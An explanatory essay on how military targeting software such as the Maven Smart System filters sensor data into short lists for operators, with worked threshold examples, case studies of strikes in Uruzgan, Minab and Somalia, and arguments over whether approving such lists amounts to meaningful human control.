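# Whether military operators can understand what algorithms filter for them

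## How battlefield data becomes a short list for an operator

Armed forces collect far more sensor data than their people can look at. Drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted communications and written reports flow into a headquarters, where software sorts them before anyone sees them. A filter is any step in which software selects, ranks, merges or summarises data before a person sees it. The operator is the person, of any rank, who reviews, approves or rejects the output. This output is usually an option set, which is a list of targets or of courses of action. A course of action is a proposed plan that sets out which unit does what, when and with which means.

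Armies use these software-generated short lists to decide what and whom to attack. An operator may be able to judge the ten entries on a list without knowing what the software left out. People disagree about whether an operator in that position really controls the use of force, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly what the software does.

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) sort these systems by whether they mainly collect and present past data, forecast what is likely to happen, or recommend what to do about it, though many do more than one. Militaries have used older, rule-based systems for decades, for example in air defence. These follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. A simple example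 is a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, which a pilot can check by hand. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and often nobody can easily trace how they got from input to output.

### Maven, the American example

The US Department of Defense's Maven Smart System is a full-scale example of such software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to apply computer vision (software that finds and labels objects in images) to drone footage. Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, distinguishes Project Maven from the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is the whole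 programme, including its target-recognition software. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which users see the results alongside many other feeds, and it is what people now usually mean by "Maven".

The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to the Pentagon official James Mazol (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Officials say it has made targeting much faster.

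Public accounts describe Maven's screens much better than its settings. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. Probasco deliberately left out the technical details because the military was using the system in operations. The steps below therefore combine what is public about Maven with how filters of this type generally work.

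### Following one truck through the filter

Suppose that a truck with a missile launcher under a tarpaulin stands beside a farm building.

First, a sensor has to point at the farm. In 2024 the Maven deployment at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. But if no drone or satellite passes while the truck is there, no image of it exists, and the farm can look the same on the map as one that somebody searched and found empty.

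People were missing battlefield data long before algorithms helped them filter it. By 2019, US drones had filmed more than 4 million hours of video, mostly over the Middle East, according to a count cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues. Before Project Maven, analysts went through such video by hand, and nobody ever watched some of the footage from Iraq and Afghanistan. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on Maven, describes five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. The gap is wider still for satellite images. The technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. It is therefore seldom fair to compare a filter with a person who has seen everything.

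Next, a detection model trained on labelled pictures gives each object in the images a label and a score for how well the object fits that label. On a Maven user's screen, a yellow box marks a potential target in live video. Because of the tarpaulin, the truck may score well as "truck" but badly as "launcher". If its "launcher" score is below the cut-off, no box marks it as a launcher. An analyst watching the raw video might still notice the odd shape, but the boxes are meant to save analysts from watching all of it. The scores also depend on what the training pictures contained. Manson recalls that when US staff began using these tools to help Ukraine in early 2022, the models were not adapted to snow or tanks, and the team had companies retrain them overnight.

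By now there may be several records of the truck: a shape in a satellite image, a radio signal intercepted nearby last night, and a line in a report from an informant in the village. Merging software works out which records concern the same object and puts one symbol on the map. Analysts used to do this themselves, sometimes with printouts from terminals in different locations. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, has said that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and about 3 percent analysing it.

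The single symbol is convenient, but it hides how old each record is, where it came from and whether the sources disagree, unless the operator opens the records behind it. The software can also show two trucks as one or one truck as two. An old record can be mistaken for a new one. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) identifies out-of-date intelligence maps as the most likely cause of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

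The software has to put the thousands of symbols on the map in some order. Klare writes that commanders using Maven can generate target lists by category, such as radar station, missile battery or senior commander, and rank the targets by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Whoever sets the categories and their weights decides much of what the operator will consider. If missile batteries rank high and the truck is still labeled "truck", it lands far down the list. If the list stops at ten, the eleventh entry is left off even when its score is almost the same as the tenth's.

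Filters can also rank people. Skynet, a programme of the US National Security Agency, reportedly collected the phone records of people in Pakistan, looked for patterns in their travel and contacts, and gave each person a score, with high scores for suspected couriers of terrorist groups. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that such programmes were probably only one part of how the US identified targets. Such a score heavily compresses the information, leaving out the journeys and calls that produced it and any innocent reasons a person might have had for making them.

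Once someone picks a target, the software suggests ways to strike it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", which suggests a weapons platform and munition for each target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. This comparison can correctly show which aircraft is best placed and still leave out the option of watching the target for another hour, because waiting is not a strike asset. Operators can think of waiting themselves, but the list doesn't prompt them to.

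The last step is the display. Cukor's original idea was a white dot on a digital map that a user could click to get coordinates. Today, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue boxes mark no-strike zones and, according to Tom's Hardware, friendly forces. Probasco explains that Maven also restricts data and adapts the screen to each user's role and clearance, which lets allies work on the same platform. As a result, two officers discussing the same truck may see different information. An empty patch of map is the hardest thing on the screen to interpret. It can mean that a sensor covered the area and detected nothing, that no sensor covered it, that an object scored just below the cut-off, or that the user lacks the clearance to see what is there.

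### What a threshold does to the list

Much depends on the threshold, which is the cut-off score in the detection step. Suppose 200 of 10,000 tracked objects are real targets, and the detector finds 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the other objects. It would flag 190 real targets and 196 objects that are not targets.

The algorithm then flags 190 of the 200 real targets and 2 percent of the other 9,800 objects, which makes 196 false alarms. The operator sees 386 boxes, of which slightly more than half are wrong, and the other ten real targets never appear.

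The detector's recall, the share of real targets it flags, is 190 out of 200, or 95 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged objects that are real targets, is 190 out of 386, or about 49 percent. A seller could also truthfully say that the detector classifies 98 percent of all objects correctly, since it is right about 9,794 of the 10,000. That figure is high mainly because most objects are not targets and the detector does not flag most of these non-targets, so an operator can learn very little from it about how many boxes on the screen mark real targets.

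A lower threshold misses fewer real targets but wrongly flags more of everything else. The middle row of the table is the case above. The other two rows use invented but plausible rates. The lower threshold finds 99 percent of real targets and wrongly flags 6 percent of everything else, while the higher one finds 80 percent and wrongly flags 0.5 percent.

| Threshold | Real targets flagged | False alarms | Precision | Real targets that never appear |
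|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 198 | 588 | 25% | 2 |
| Middle | 190 | 196 | 49% | 10 |
| Higher | 160 | 49 | 77% | 40 |

The right row depends on the situation. A commander who fears a missile attack may want the top one, and a commander in a crowded city may want the bottom one. Bateman and Manson discuss a similar choice. They report that people in the US military expect to accept more error in a war at sea, where civilian ships have had time to leave, than in a fight on land, especially in a city. Choosing a threshold means choosing whom to put at risk, but an operator who did not set it sees only more or fewer boxes, which look like a fact about the battlefield.

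Even when the threshold stays the same, precision changes with the number of real targets present. If the same detector is moved to a quieter district, with 20 real targets among the 10,000 objects, it flags 19 of them along with about 200 false alarms, and precision falls from 49 percent to under 9 percent. The boxes look exactly the same in both districts, so an operator who learned in the busy one to expect about half the boxes to be real targets would be badly wrong in the quiet one.

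Human review can remove false alarms from the list, which raises precision, but it doesn't improve recall because nobody reviews the objects that the detector left unboxed. In Maven, analysts check the labels that the software produces, and Schuyler Moore, then technology chief at Central Command, told Bloomberg in 2024 that people double-checked its recommendations. A perfect review would remove all 196 false alarms and leave 190 real targets on the list. The other ten would still be missing. To find them, someone would have to search the 9,614 objects that the detector passed over, which contain roughly one real target per 960.

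### What language models add

Palantir added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to Maven in late 2024 by connecting it to Anthropic's Claude. Users can ask the models questions in ordinary language and have them analyze uploaded documents. In an interview with Manson cited by CSIS, a former technology chief for Maven at the US mapping-intelligence agency said the models can also process thousands of computer-vision detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action.

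Accounts differ slightly on how close the language models come to finding targets. In Bateman and Manson, Manson says the models speed up the steps around detection, while computer vision does the detection itself. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish broadcaster's summary of BBC reporting from October 2026, reports that the models help identify potential targets from material that analysts had first reviewed, and help write one-page reports for superiors. The two accounts are compatible, because a model that processes no images can still point to a pattern in the detections, which a person may then treat as a target. The effect on volume seems large. Manson's figures, as GZERO Media (2026) gives them, are about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them.

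The one-page report is itself a filter. Terrill reports that US officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At one page a minute, a person could read 480 pages in eight hours, so reading everything would take 12,500 people. People will therefore see most of that text only through the software's output.

Omissions are harder to measure in a summary than in a detector's output. Testers can count the real targets in a set of images and see how many the detector flagged, but there is no agreed list of what a summary should keep. For example, if an informant reports that a truck might be a launcher but that a neighbour thinks it belongs to a grain dealer, the summary "possible launcher at farm" contains no false statement, but it omits the neighbour's view. Language models can also add details that were not in the source, and these read as smoothly as the true ones. If a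 staff officer then builds a briefing on the summary, the commander who reads it is two steps removed from the informant's report.

The details an operator sees depend partly on which model summarises the reports, and the models change. In October 2026 the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over the company's limits on their use, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reported that Palantir's technology chief said the work is now done by models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with freely downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He also said that the switch had not disrupted operations. That may well be so, but two models that summarise the same reports will not keep the same details,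 even if the page layout stays the same.

### The operator's job and its characteristic errors

An officer who once searched images and plotted targets by hand now tells the software what to look for, watches what comes back and steps in when something seems wrong. Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors automated systems, and steps in when needed, instead of doing the task directly.

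With a human "in" the loop, a system acts only after a person approves, while with a human "on" the loop, it goes ahead unless a person stops it. Decision-support systems usually put a human in the loop for the strike, but the same officer can have no role in the detection. In the worked example, nobody approved the decision to leave 9,614 objects without a box. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that neither arrangement guarantees any particular quality of human involvement, partly because a targeting process often involves several systems and many people.

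To do the job well, an operator needs situation awareness, which researchers divide into three levels. The first is perceiving the relevant facts, such as a truck standing beside a farm. The second is understanding what they mean, for example that the truck carries a launcher and its crew is preparing to fire. The third is predicting what will happen next, such as the truck firing and driving off within twenty minutes. Filters affect all three levels. A missed detection removes a fact, a bad merge or a careless summary distorts the meaning, and a ranked list of courses of action relies on a forecast that the operator may not have made.

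Operators can make two basic kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice, such as approving a strike on one of the 196 false alarms. An omission error is missing something because the system did not point it out, such as one of the ten real targets it did not box. Automation bias, which means relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants, can cause both. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting output that deserves to be followed. An operator who accepted every box would approve 196 false targets, and one who ignored every box would reject 190 real ones. To use the filter well, an operator has to judge each box individually, which requires information beyond the box itself.

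Meaningful human control is the demand that people, rather than machines, actually decide on the use of force, with enough understanding, time and power to refuse. The phrase became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, but it also applies to decision support. One of these conditions can fail even when the others are met. An officer may fully understand a target but have only twenty seconds to decide, or may have several hours but lack the authority to refuse.

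### Three things an operator might understand

"Understanding" in that definition can refer to the situation, the options on offer or the filter that produced them, and a person can understand one of these well and another poorly.

Understanding the situation at the farm means knowing what the truck is, who is in the building, and what will probably happen in the next hour. An operator can learn this from the system or from other sources, such as another drone pass or a call to someone who knows the area.

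Understanding the options means knowing what each proposal involves and why it is on the list. This includes knowing why the software ranks one aircraft above another, for example because it is closer or has more fuel, and what its bomb would do to the house next door. An operator might know all of this even when the target is a grain dealer's truck and not a military one.

Understanding the filter means knowing how it produces the list and where it tends to go wrong, which does not require reading the code. A nurse has similar knowledge of a monitor that gives false alarms when the patient moves. In the case of the truck, the operator would know where the threshold sits, that tarpaulins lower the score, that the map layer is two years old, and that the list stops at ten. Of the three kinds of understanding, only this one directly concerns what the filter left off the screen, and an operator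 cannot gain it by looking harder at the items shown.

Some of the soldiers who developed Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises told Probasco's team that they had noticed the algorithm still worked, but less well, as the weather shifted. They went to the developers, who improved it for different kinds of weather. These soldiers had the unusual advantage of using the software in regular exercises, on a 90-day cycle of building and testing, with its engineers close by. Most of the more than 100,000 people who now use Maven can't be in that position, so they have to learn about the filter from their training, experience on the job or the screen itself.

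## The case that filtering helps people understand the battlefield

Many commanders, officials and analysts think software that gathers and sorts data helps people understand the battlefield better, because it leaves them more time to think about the data. They accept that a filter hides things from its user, but they think the fair comparison is with an officer working without one, who has too many screens and too little time.

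*Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) describes an order that all US Marine Corps units report their activities through ODIN, a tool inside Maven, from July 2026. Units used to write situation reports as documents, which staff compiled and passed between commands. With ODIN, Marines enter structured data, and the software combines it on a continuously updated dashboard. Officials say this will stop the Corps from being "data-rich but information-poor". Terrill also quotes CSIS's view that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or judgement.

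A commander with such a dashboard will probably learn sooner where each unit is and what it is doing. But a form with fixed fields also filters information. A lieutenant who would once have written that the villagers seemed nervous can now report that only if the form has a field for it.

### More than people can take in

US Air Force drones over Afghanistan and Iraq filmed about 24 years' worth of video in 2009, nearly three times as much as in 2007, according to Pentagon Brief's *Military Deluged in Drone Intelligence* (2010), a blog's excerpt from a New York Times article. That is an average of 24 drones filming at any moment, few enough that analysts at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia watched every second of the footage that streamed in. They had difficulty with all the other work they had to do while watching.

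*In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) describes a 25-year-old lieutenant at Langley who monitored ten overhead screens for 12 hours a day. He followed as many as 30 chats with commanders and troops, held a phone to one ear and listened to the pilot of a spy plane in the other. Every day, people like him across the Air Force's network reviewed 1,000 hours of video, 1,000 high-altitude photographs and hundreds of hours of intercepted signals, mostly phone calls.

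Researchers found limits that training could not remove. At George Mason University, volunteers directed simulated drones while wearing caps that measured their brain activity. As the number of drones and the pace of instructions rose, the researchers saw sharp spikes in a signal that usually indicates extreme overload. In Army tests in Orlando, soldiers who operated a tank while monitoring remote video often failed to see targets right around them. Michael Barnes, whose group ran the Orlando tests, still opposed holding back the flow of data. He compared doing so to giving up cars because people die on the roads. These experiments are good evidence that people become overloaded, but they don't show that a filter would have helped, since none of the volunteers had one.

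*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, makes a broader version of the argument. Armed forces have built large staffs and careful procedures over centuries, and they still make terrible mistakes. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and a US aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Software can process more information than a staff can, and it doesn't get tired. The report also argues that as the tools improve, a growing body of data becomes easier to understand and work with. If so, operators can understand more even as they personally see a shrinking share of the data.

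### The Uruzgan attack

Air Force and Army officials have blamed information overload for one of the worst losses of civilian life in the Afghan war. At about three in the morning on 21 February 2010, a US special forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack them. A few miles to the north, the crew of a US gunship noticed three vehicles heading towards the village.

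The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) explains that the ground commander could not see the vehicles, so he relied on a Predator drone crew at an air base in Nevada. Image analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent the crew their observations by chat. At 05:36 they reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and a minute later wrote that the child was helping the men load it, according to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction of the night on the blog Geographical Imaginations.

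Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, traces such messages through the transcripts. The Predator crew disputed them, and after a long exchange between the analysts, the crew and the air controller beside the ground commander, the children were described as "adolescents". The controller said a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The pilot took the passengers getting out to pray as proof that they were Taliban, and the crew called it "flanking" when the vehicles turned west, away from the village.

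At 08:46 two helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. Within 25 minutes, observers had reported women and children at the scene, and nobody found any weapons. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together at night for safety. Village elders named 23 dead, while US investigators counted 15 or 16.

Major General Timothy McHale led the official inquiry, which produced a file of about 2,000 pages. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives the main conclusions:

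- The drone crew reported inaccurately, and "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force.
- Command posts failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not a threat.
- The ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or where they were going.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. The published findings do not mention overload. Officials gave that explanation to Shanker and Richtel the following January. They said the crew did not focus enough on the reports of children because they had to watch the video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges. One senior officer agreed, but added that the deaths would not have happened "if we had just slowed things down and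 thought deliberately."

Holder argues instead that the crew already wanted to strike and looked for facts that would make it lawful, namely weapons, adult men and a hostile manoeuvre. He does not claim that they knew the passengers were civilians. The transcripts support him on one important point, since the crew read the message about a child and disputed it, rather than losing it among other messages. The Florida unit had also doubled up every position that night, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Post-Atomic Eyes*, but the extra staff did not prevent the mistake. Overload may still help explain why nobody reconsidered in more than three hours, so both accounts could be partly right.

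Uruzgan also supports the case for software because the people involved were already filtering the information. The analysts summarised the video for the crew, the crew summarised it for the controller, and the word that reached the commander was "adolescents". Whether software would have helped depends on its design. A system that put the analysts' first message on the commander's screen would have shown him the word "child". A system that merged all the reports into a single symbol for a hostile convoy would have hidden the disagreement even more completely than the people did.

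### Twenty people in place of 2,000

In 2022, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. This comparison is the best-known figure supporters cite. The corps' first experiment with the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

The comparison measures how many people the work required, not how well they understood each target, how many targets were wrong or how many civilians the resulting strikes would have harmed. The settings also differ, because the 2003 staff were fighting a war, while the corps developed its Maven methods in exercises.

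Suppose, for illustration, that the group of 2,000 and the group of 20 each handle 200 targets a day, and everyone works ten hours. The larger group has 100 working hours for each target, and the smaller group has one. Supporters would reply that most of the 100 hours went into finding and copying data, and Drew Cukor's estimate that analysis took up only about 3 percent of the time supports this. But 3 percent of 100 hours is still three hours, so even if software did all the gathering, the smaller group would have a third as much time to think about each target. It would understand the targets better only if the software also did some of the thinking, or if the larger group had wasted much of its three hours.

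A headquarters can also use the time it saves to handle more targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to a Washington Post report cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco open their report with a statement that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, posted on X on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war. He wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot and when to shoot. He added that advanced AI tools can cut processes that once took hours or even days to seconds.

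Cooper's statement addresses the fear that a machine will fire by itself. It covers who makes the final decision and how fast the preparation goes, but not how much the decision-maker knows about what the preparation left out. A supporter could fairly say that commanders have always approved work they did not do themselves, and that a commander in 2003 could not have checked the work of 2,000 people either.

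### Uses beyond targeting

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the armed forces to use the same kind of software for other work that involves large amounts of scattered data. Their first proposal is to add data on ammunition stocks, transport and road conditions to Maven, so that it always has a draft ammunition order ready for a commander to review. If Maven lets artillery units fire faster, they will also run out of shells faster. Planners currently learn what each unit has left from reports with a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, then coordinate deliveries by voice, email and chat.

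Their second proposal is harder. US forces plan air strikes in a 72-hour cycle, from a commander's guidance to the start of the missions. Planners match each target to a weapon and each weapon to an aircraft, then find a crew, fuel tankers and any escorts. They have kept much of the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and different commands can use different versions, which the authors warn can lead to civilian harm or attacks on friendly forces. A single shared list would help everyone understand the plan and make late changes easier. During the invasion of Iraq, one of the authors saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly lose patience with the three- or four-day wait.

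The authors do not think software can replace planners' judgement about how to carry out a mission. The tools they propose do not exist yet. The authors expect the main obstacle to be access to data, much of which is in individual units' own files. In a series of experiments called DASH, the US Air Force has tested software that suggests courses of action.

The argument for filtering is stronger in logistics than in targeting. An army knows how many artillery batteries it has, so a planner can notice if one is missing from the list. If the software gets a battery's stock wrong, someone there can count the shells. In targeting, no one has a complete list of the enemy's trucks to check the screen against. If filtering worked well for ammunition, that would be good evidence that software can organise known things, but much weaker evidence that it helps people notice unknown ones.

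### Does better filtering mean less civilian harm?

Some supporters also argue that better filtering would save civilians. They cite the strike on the school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials blame people for the mistake. Analysts had kept the target list for decades, and they missed or failed to record public information about the school. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Albergotti argues that an AI system would be unlikely to make this error, and that a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented the disaster.

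This is plausible, since comparing old and new images is tedious work that suits a computer. Reviewers could have asked for such a comparison in the last day or two before the strike, but it is unclear whether anyone did. AI mostly helped the military find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed target already on the list. The former officials' own explanation is that people fed Maven out-of-date data, so a filter was in use and passed the error along. Image recognition also has limits. Military Times puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, and quotes the head of a Ukrainian drone company as saying that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of all targets because the rest are camouflaged.

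The argument about Minab concerns one strike and rests on what might have happened. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a November 2026 investigation by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, compares many US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. The military introduced Maven's image recognition there in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. Airwars used its own records of strikes attributed to US forces to compare the two years before that date with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, and the deaths per strike in the table are calculated from its figures.

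| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain, because it is based on only about nine harmful strikes before Maven and a little over thirty after. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

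Other things changed in Somalia too. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country as areas of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces had previously needed to show a threat to the United States, but could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab. Lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

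The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes made under both strict and loose rules. Nearly two years after the change, US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, would not say whether the designation was still in force or which areas it covered, so outsiders cannot sort the strikes by the rules that applied to them. They also cannot sort the strikes by whether Maven was involved, because the Pentagon rarely discloses that. Bot Mutiny quotes the investigation's statement that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible".

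The death counts are disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page, estimates that 91 to 167 civilians died in the whole campaign, based on incidents that US forces confirmed or at least two credible sources reported. US forces had confirmed five deaths. The new study's two minimums total 104, more than the archived minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so Airwars has probably either added cases since or counted some that the archived estimate left out. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, Africa Command accepts responsibility only when most of the evidence points to its forces, and it has admitted harm in some cases after first denying it.

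A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war." As quoted in Bot Mutiny, the reply contains no figures for Somalia. The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon.

The study can't show that Maven caused more deaths, but it does count against a confident claim that Maven reduced them, because nothing in the Somali record suggests it did. Supporters can object that the software was much worse then. Manson's book puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, though, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

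Strikes rose from 64 to 153, so even a much better filter would have had to cut civilian deaths per strike by almost 60 percent to keep the total at 25. One of Maven's purposes is to find more targets, so a filter can make each strike safer for civilians while total civilian deaths rise.

In October 2019, while US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, most of the surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, according to Shabibi, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second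 review. If his account is right, the filter did what its supporters promise and showed the commander a vehicle he would otherwise not have known about, but it could not identify the men inside as farm workers.

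## The case that approving a filtered list is not real control

Armed forces usually offer a decision like the ground commander's near Barisha as proof of human control. Many scholars of law, ethics and international relations find the proof weak, because a person can approve a strike without having any reason for it beyond the system's own output. No single writer owns their argument, but its steps are these:

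1. A person controls a decision only if they can accept or refuse for reasons of their own.
2. An operator who approves entries in an option set sees mainly what the software selected.
3. Finding independent reasons takes data, time and skill, which the armed forces bought the software to save.
4. Operators will therefore often approve without such reasons, and approval can become a formality.

### Reasons of one's own

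The idea that control requires one's own reasons comes from moral philosophy. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz takes it from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On her reading, people act as moral agents when they see themselves as responsible to others, know enough to foresee the likely results of their actions, and make decisions through a process that is their own, free from duress or undue influence.

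Two officers might approve a strike on the truck at the farm, one after seeing the launcher on a second drone pass and the other after seeing only a yellow box. Both click the same button, but only the first could have refused because of something she learned about the truck.

A system's track record also gives an officer a reason to approve its targets. If she knows that the last hundred boxes it drew in this valley all marked launchers, she has good grounds to trust the next one. But those grounds support every box in the valley equally, so they can't help her refuse the one that is wrong. A track record can therefore justify using the system without giving her control over a particular strike, which requires a reason specific to that target.

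Counting refusals doesn't settle whether operators have such reasons. If an operator in the earlier example refused 20 of the 386 boxes at random, they would remove about ten false alarms and ten real targets. The records would show active human review, but the list would be no more accurate.

### A view that software has selected

Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, argues that the features targeting software selects may not be the ones that matter for deciding whether someone is a lawful target. The operator receives a finished target profile without the mass of data behind it, and so loses the context that data contained. Schwarz gives the example of a neural network that distinguished wolves from dogs by whether there was snow in the background. Someone who saw only its labels would find them reliable until it labeled a dog in snow as a wolf.

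In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, who study the law of targeting, examine the systems that Israel has reportedly used since October 2023. They object to calling such software "support", arguing that it increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Bode (2025) adds in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the phrase "human in the loop" draws attention to the final approval and away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data.

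Villar thinks people can still judge for themselves when a tool only displays the information it has gathered, but she objects to tools that generate targets. Bode similarly distinguishes processing data from nominating targets. The distinction is useful but less clear than Villar suggests, since a map that leaves out everything below a cut-off score is already filtered. Villar's claim that algorithms do not infer context is also dated. Language models can now add an informant's report or last week's sightings to a target's file, which gives the operator some context, though the software still selects it.

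### The cost of checking

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes the result as a "choice architecture", an arrangement of information and options that steers the person choosing. Software speeds up the work, multiplies the number of decisions and presents its output in smooth, confident language. Operators increasingly approve that output when they should be questioning the intelligence behind it. In Woodcock and Dorsey's view, the delays in the old process, which engineers treat as friction to remove, gave people time to verify and doubt.

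Suppose an analyst needs 20 minutes to check one object, with a fresh drone pass or a call to someone nearby. Checking all 386 boxes would take about 129 hours, while searching all 10,000 objects would take about 3,333 hours. A headquarters could check every box and still save 96 percent of the work, so the critics' third step is too strong for the entries on the list. It holds much better for the objects the filter left out, because looking for missed targets means repeating most of the original search.

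A headquarters may not spend the 129 hours. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces recently attacked about 5,000 targets within 96 hours. At 20 minutes each, the checks would have kept about 17 people busy around the clock. A large military could manage that, though it would also have needed 5,000 new observations from sensors already in heavy use. Even at that pace, approval need not become a formality, but it is likely to become one if commanders use all the time they save to attack more targets.

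A check also has to draw on something other than the data that produced the entry. A former analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency said in a documentary that target records went years without review, despite a rule that staff revalidate them every three to five years. Woodcock and Dorsey connect this to the Minab school strike. An operator who looked up the school in the same old database would have found the same error. They argue that AI turned old data into strikes faster and left fewer chances to catch the mistake. That is plausible, but they infer it from how such systems work and do not show who looked at the school's record or for how long.

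### What an empty approval does

Bode calls control "nominal" when a person only appears at the end of the process, and warns that the human may be "ornamental". Branka Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, fears that judgement will become a procedure that people complete without much reflection. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other things, states ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated".

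Approval without real control can also misplace blame. Bode uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a process they barely influenced. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, worries instead that commanders will use the system as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility. After the same strike, a junior officer could be blamed for approving it and a senior officer excused because the software recommended it.

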